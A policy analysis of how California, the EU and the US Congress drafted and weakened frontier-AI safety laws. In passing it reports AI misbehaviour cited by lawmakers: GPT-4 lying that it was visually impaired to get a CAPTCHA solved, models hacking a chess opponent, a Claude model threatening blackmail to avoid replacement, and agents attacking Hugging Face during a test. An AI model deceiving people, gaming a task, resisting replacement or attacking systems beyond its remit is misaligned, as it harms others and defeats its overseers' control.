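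Opponents reply that such duties would restrict useful models without keeping dangerous ones away from criminals, who can download a similar model if one is already available. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Lieu's office notes that American officials were debating whether to restrict models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. A duty that bound only American developers could push users towards foreign models. Open weights also let a hospital analyse records without sending them to an AI company, and let researchers examine a model without its developer's permission. Banks and sellers of synthetic DNA can block some misuse whichever model a criminal uses.

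The objection about available alternatives is strong for a model that is less capable than those already on the internet. It is much weaker for the first open-weight model with a new and dangerous ability, since no alternative exists yet. Special duties would do the most good for that first model, and a regulator could exempt weaker models from them. The regulator would still need a fixed limit for the worst abilities, because otherwise developers would be able to cite one reckless release to excuse every later one.

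Malfunctions need a different approach, because whoever runs an open-weight agent can usually stop that copy. The operator should therefore have the duty to monitor it and switch it off. Despite Lieu's remark, the Kill Switch bill's definitions might cover a large cloud company that earned at least $500 million by selling access to a powerful open-weight model. The company would have to be able to shut down its own service, but not the copies on other people's computers.

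## Three cases followed from harm to rule

Legislatures rarely follow the steps from harm to duty in order. California, the European Union and the US Congress each drafted a law first, gathered much of their evidence afterwards, and changed the text when companies, campaigners or other politicians objected. Comparing the versions shows how much of each change came from evidence and how much from pressure.

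### California's first bill and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the legislature in 2024 and targeted "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would have required developers to have a safety protocol before training began, use an outside auditor and be able to shut the model down completely. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a model covered by the bill.

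If a model caused death, injury or loss of property, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the penalty for a first offence could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

The 10^26 threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of models above that size to report their security measures and test results to the Commerce Department, as the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recounts. SB 1047, SB 53, New York's act and the FRONTIER bill used the same number. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the number remained in use. No study had shown that models become dangerous at that size.

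OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic, after winning some amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, warned that it would damage academic and open-source research. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said it did not account for how people use a model, so even the basic functions of a large system would face strict standards. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted a rule "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not say what finding would be enough, so nobody could later tell whether the state had met his condition.

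### The expert group and the May 2025 hearing

Newsom then asked three people to lead a group of experts: Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June.

The group relied on existing research and the history of other industries rather than running new tests of AI models. Its examples included tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. The group concluded that governments should make AI developers disclose what they know, because developers have the fullest information about their own models. This is a good argument for disclosure, since the tobacco example shows that companies may hide a danger. But it isn't the evidence Newsom had asked for,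 because it doesn't show how dangerous a frontier model is.

The group recommended disclosure, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside assessment. In support of outside assessment, it argued that thousands of people are willing to look for a model's faults, far more than any company employs, and that they have more varied backgrounds and fewer commercial ties to the developer.

Legislators held their hearing on 27 May, between the draft and the final report. The committee's paper covered narrow decision tools as well as frontier models, and the evidence about the tools was much stronger. Amazon abandoned an automated hiring system in 2015 because it excluded women. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate replaced cancelled exams with an algorithm, which gave a disproportionate number of failing grades to low-income students. A county in Pennsylvania trained a child-welfare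 tool only on families who used public services, so it singled out poor families for investigation.

The only evidence the committee cited for loss of control came from tests. In one, GPT-4 tried to hire a person through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps bots out, and claimed to be a human with impaired vision. In another, models that were losing at chess sometimes tried to hack the opposing program. The committee noted that experts disagreed considerably about the risk, partly because there was little evidence, though the amount was growing.

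Yet in 2025 California enacted SB 53, the frontier bill, while the main bill on automated decisions stalled. The most likely explanation is that the stalled bill would have bound many more people and organizations. SB 53 places its main duties on a few rich companies, several of which already did most of what it requires. A law on decision tools would apply to employers, landlords and hospitals throughout the state.

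### How SB 53 shrank

The committee's September analysis of SB 53 repeated the May examples of loss of control and added a test in which a Claude 4 model, told that it would soon be replaced, indicated that it would blackmail the engineer managing the change. But the bill's duties shrank over the summer, and the committee says the purpose was to "address opposition concerns".

Besides dropping the independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, legislators made changes that attracted less notice:

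- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, which leaves out auditors and the outside specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, and now send the state confidential summaries.
- A false statement about risk no longer breaks the law if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.
- A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a loss of property, so SB 53 does contain the exclusion that New York and the federal bill also have.
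- Cities and counties may not regulate frontier models themselves.

Two of the changes went against the advice of the experts whose report the bill was meant to implement. They had stressed independent assessment, but the legislature dropped the audits. They had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. But the legislature kept a revenue threshold and raised it fivefold.

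The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted that second warning when they opposed the bill. They argued that the bill should cover risky models regardless of who makes them. This position served their largest members, who would otherwise face requirements that smaller competitors do not, but it also matched what the experts had written.

Legislators refused three of the trade groups' requests. The groups had asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, objected to the quarterly summaries and opposed a separate whistleblower rule for one industry. Anthropic supported the bill, which it told the committee would "formalize practices" that leading developers already followed. It warned that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

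Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His two complaints about what SB 1047 targeted apply almost as well to SB 53, since its threshold is still 10^26 training operations and it still takes no account of how people use a model. But SB 53 imposes a lighter burden, mostly requiring documents, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases. The outcome is defensible because limited evidence can justify a light rule more easily than a heavy one, but it didn't result from any new measurement of risk.

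### Europe adds models to a law about uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to prevent particular uses of AI from harming health, safety and fundamental rights. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and placed strict duties on others, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. A chatbot's provider would mainly have had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine. The Commission assumed that the danger came from how AI was used, so the proposal had no category for a model with thousands of uses.

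Work on changing this began before the release of ChatGPT, which often gets the credit. France proposed rules for general-purpose systems in the first half of 2022, when it chaired the meetings of EU governments. The governments adopted a position that included such systems on 6 December 2022, only six days after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT then made the subject urgent, and in June 2023 the European Parliament approved a tougher version with duties for the developers of foundation models.

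In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding duties and wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two young companies that hoped to compete with American ones, had lobbied against strict rules. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties, reserved the heaviest for the most capable models, and left much of the detail to a code of practice that independent experts would draft.

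The experts' first draft, in November 2024, named six systemic risks: cyber offence, chemical, biological and similar weapons, loss of control, manipulation, large-scale discrimination, and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, only the first four were compulsory for every company to assess, and the final Code kept those four.

The case for dropping discrimination from the compulsory list is that it usually arises when somebody uses a model to make decisions about people, which the Act's rules on high-risk uses already address. A developer can test whether a model prefers one group of names on invented CVs, but cannot predict how thousands of employers will use it. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were narrowing a text that elected politicians had agreed. They had a point, because the Act's preamble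 mentions discrimination among the effects of these models. Under the final Code, companies must still consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

Automated AI research was removed from the list when it seemed distant. Sixteen months after the final Code, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the company's early warning threshold for that risk. The duty to look for other risks may still cover it, but a company has more freedom to conclude that an unlisted risk doesn't apply.

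### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years, including its rules on general-purpose models. In November the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus, arguing that companies could not comply with the high-risk rules on time because the technical standards explaining how to do so were late.

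The amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates for high-risk systems below come from *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, which the National Law Review published that month.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
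| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to fine developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The amendment also gave providers of generative AI systems already on sale more time to start marking the systems' output as artificial. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. The companies got a shorter pause than they had asked for, and it covered only part of the Act.

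The EU thus delayed its protection against the harms with the most recorded victims. Rejected job applicants must wait until the end of 2027 for it, while the rules for models, which address loss of control and biological weapons, are already in force. The model rules bind few companies and had a finished code to explain them. The high-risk rules, which cover hiring tools, bind many companies and lacked standards, so their delay doesn't mean the Commission considered those tools harmless. As in California, lawmakers found it easier to keep a rule that few companies had to follow.

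The amendment also banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The Commission's proposal had not included it. Support for a ban grew early in 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of these images. A single scandal did change the law in this case, but the evidence already supported a ban, because Kapoor and colleagues had judged in 2024 that the marginal risk from such images was considerable.

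### Congress before and after the July incident

The federal bill began as part of a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released in June 2026. The draft covered cybersecurity, the workforce, education and research as well as catastrophic risk, and would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. A safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

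Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the catastrophic-risk part separately, as the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office dated its summary of the bill 21 July, two days before the introduction and the same day OpenAI told the public that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The drafters had therefore made their main choices before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible.

The sponsors still used the incident to argue for the bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, who called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Another co-sponsor, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, spoke of "a four-alarm fire". Houchin's argument is stronger than most such arguments because the bill would require a report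 of such an incident even if nobody was hurt.

Critics had changed the bill more than the incident did. The new version overrode state law only on the catastrophic risks it covered. Lori Trahan's office says this met the main concern of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft and now backed the bill. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" but still wanted improvements. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) took a similar position.

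Even if Congress passed the bill, much of its content would still have to be written. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing of verifiers. Companies would then get a second chance to lobby, this time with officials and with less press attention.

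### The Senate's duty of care

By September three senators were negotiating a bill of their own: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what aides and a lobbyist told Reuters. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

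A duty of care sets an aim and lets the developer choose the method. The commerce secretary could ask for proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty adapts as technology changes, unlike a fixed list of tests. Its weakness is that "reasonable" is hard to judge for loss of control, because courts usually compare a company with its industry's good practice and no settled practice exists yet. This is why the senators' main dispute, over who would run the safety tests, matters. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts.

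Cruz described the talks as about biological and nuclear threats, but the event that had brought AI safety into the news that summer was a malfunction during a hacking test, with no malicious person involved. A law focused on weapons might do nothing to prevent another escape like that one.

Before the August recess, Cruz had also cancelled a committee session on the subject so he could focus on child safety. Child safety has documented victims and grieving parents who can testify, and it appeals to both parties.

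### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

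The most important difference is whether the government can act before a court rules. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order that the developer would then contest, so the model could stay off while a judge decided. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to win in court first, and the model could stay on until then. Proving that a catastrophe is imminent would be extremely hard because researchers have no agreed way to measure the risk, so the government might never use this power.

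Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved early, because the June export controls had led it to cut off every user of two of its models. A government that can immediately shut off a company's main product can do so by mistake or for political reasons. The FRONTIER bill's quick hearing and 45-day limit are meant to address this worry without making officials wait for a court.

The lack of a licensing requirement is harder to defend. If anyone can call themselves an evaluator, a developer can choose a lenient one, and no official can bar that evaluator from practising. But few organisations can currently do this work, so a slow licensing office could leave developers with nobody to hire.

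### Trahan's revisions and the new Congress

On the same Wednesday in October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In November, Democrats won both chambers. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reported that they were preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and liability.

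Trahan announced an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November. In her news release, which Targeted News Service carried, she summarized the bill section by section and said the full text would follow. A summary can't settle the questions the July version left open. For example, whether a developer may point to a rival's chatbot as "publicly available" help depends on a few words in one clause, and summaries tend to omit such words.

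The pressure kept rising. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that leading Democrats wanted new restrictions because of what Axios had learned about safety alarms inside the AI companies. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) cited unauthorised cyberattacks by AI models as a source of fears that AI could escape human control altogether.

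No federal safety statute had resulted by 5 December. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a different majority.

### Who may regulate: the dispute over state law

People have argued as much over whether Congress should override state AI laws as over the safety duties themselves. In May 2025, when California held its hearing, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on all state AI regulation. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The three-year ban in the June 2026 draft was already a retreat from the ten-year proposal, and the July bill retreated further by letting states keep their laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing.

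Supporters of an override want one national standard. Representative Scott Peters, another co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, contrasted it with "a fifty-state patchwork". Opponents fear that Congress will replace working state laws with something weaker, or with nothing. To address this, Lori Trahan's office (2026) proposed in June that state attorneys general enforce the national standard together with the federal government. That protects the public if federal officials are reluctant to act, but it does not help if the standard itself is too weak, because the states would be enforcing the same standard.

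Developers could also temporarily face fewer duties than they do now if the state duties ended on the day the President signed the bill but the federal minimum requirements took effect six months or more later. The bill could prevent this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal rules replaced them.

SB 53 contains a less drastic way to avoid duplication. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rules if the federal standard is equivalent or stricter. A company would then file only one report.

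### What moved lawmakers

| | California | European Union | US Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm behind the first draft | Mass casualties or very large damage | Unsafe or unfair uses of AI | Catastrophic risk, in a much broader bill |
| What added urgency | Washington's retreat from AI regulation | ChatGPT, then the Grok images | OpenAI's July incident |
| What negotiation removed | The ban on risky releases, the audits and most of the penalty | Two risks from the compulsory list; high-risk duties for 12 to 16 months | Most of the override of state law |
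| Position on 5 December 2026 | Law in force | Rules for models in force, high-risk rules postponed | No statute |

Events mostly changed the speed of legislation and had less effect on its content. Drafts on the subject already existed when ChatGPT was released and when Hugging Face was broken into, and both events made it easier to find votes. Only the Grok images led fairly directly to a new rule. The influence of research is even harder to trace in the texts. One clear case is SB 53's exclusion of publicly available information, which follows the expert group's advice about marginal risk. But no legislature raised or lowered a threshold because of a trial's result.

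The case for regulation relied on weapons to show that AI could kill enough people to be a catastrophic risk, and on malfunctions for examples of events that had actually happened. The weapons argument also appealed to politicians such as Cruz who are otherwise wary of regulation. In Congress, malfunctions created the demand for a law, while malicious use shaped at least part of the proposed legislation. In Europe, the case began with unintended harm to people's rights, and weapons were added later.

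Industry lobbying weakened outside checks more than disclosure requirements. California still requires developers to publish their frameworks but does not require independent audits, and Anthropic's draft would have left evaluators unlicensed. Companies have more to fear from an outsider with the power to judge their practices inadequate than from a duty to describe those practices. OpenAI's support for compulsory audits is an exception. Advocacy groups also lobbied successfully, persuading Trahan and Obernolte to protect most state laws.

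### Recurring faults and how to spot them

The most familiar fault is legislating for the last incident, which produces a rule that fits one event so closely that it misses the next. An observer can test for this by changing a single fact. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have been doing routine office work instead of taking a hacking test, or could have belonged to a start-up with no revenue. If a bill would cover the real incident but not these versions, its drafters have probably written it too narrowly.

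Some sponsors mistakenly cite an incident that their own bill would not cover, as Lieu may have done with the AI Kill Switch Act. Checking the incident against the bill's definitions and exclusions takes only a few minutes. If the text was written before the incident, the bill may still be good, but the incident can't be the reason for its details.

Supporters of a rule also use evidence of one harm to argue for regulating another. Proof that agents escape from test environments does not show that a novice can make a virus, and a biased hiring tool is little evidence of either. A sign of this problem is that the examples in speeches don't match the conduct described in the operative clauses. SB 53 is a mild case. The chess and blackmail experiments helped justify the law, but a developer that repeated them would not have to report the results, because the act excludes tests designed to provoke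 deception.

When opponents weaken a bill, its statement of the danger often stays the same. Legislators can then say they have acted against catastrophic risk, even though the bill has lost the clause that would have checked a company's claims. Readers can compare the versions and ask whether any new evidence accompanied each cut. In California, the committee cited the opposition's concerns as the reason in its list of amendments.

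Demands for more evidence deserve the same scrutiny. Newsom's demand led to a useful report but set no test that anyone could apply later. An official making a serious request would specify the measurement, the date and the result that would change their mind, as well as who will pay for the work. Otherwise a government can keep asking for evidence indefinitely, or declare itself satisfied whenever the politics become easier.

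Numbers copied from one law to the next, such as 10^26 operations, are easy to detect. Copying helps companies, because they can work out once whether all of the laws apply to them. But a number isn't better supported because several laws repeat it. An observer should look for the original calculation, and for a date by which somebody has to check whether it still makes sense.
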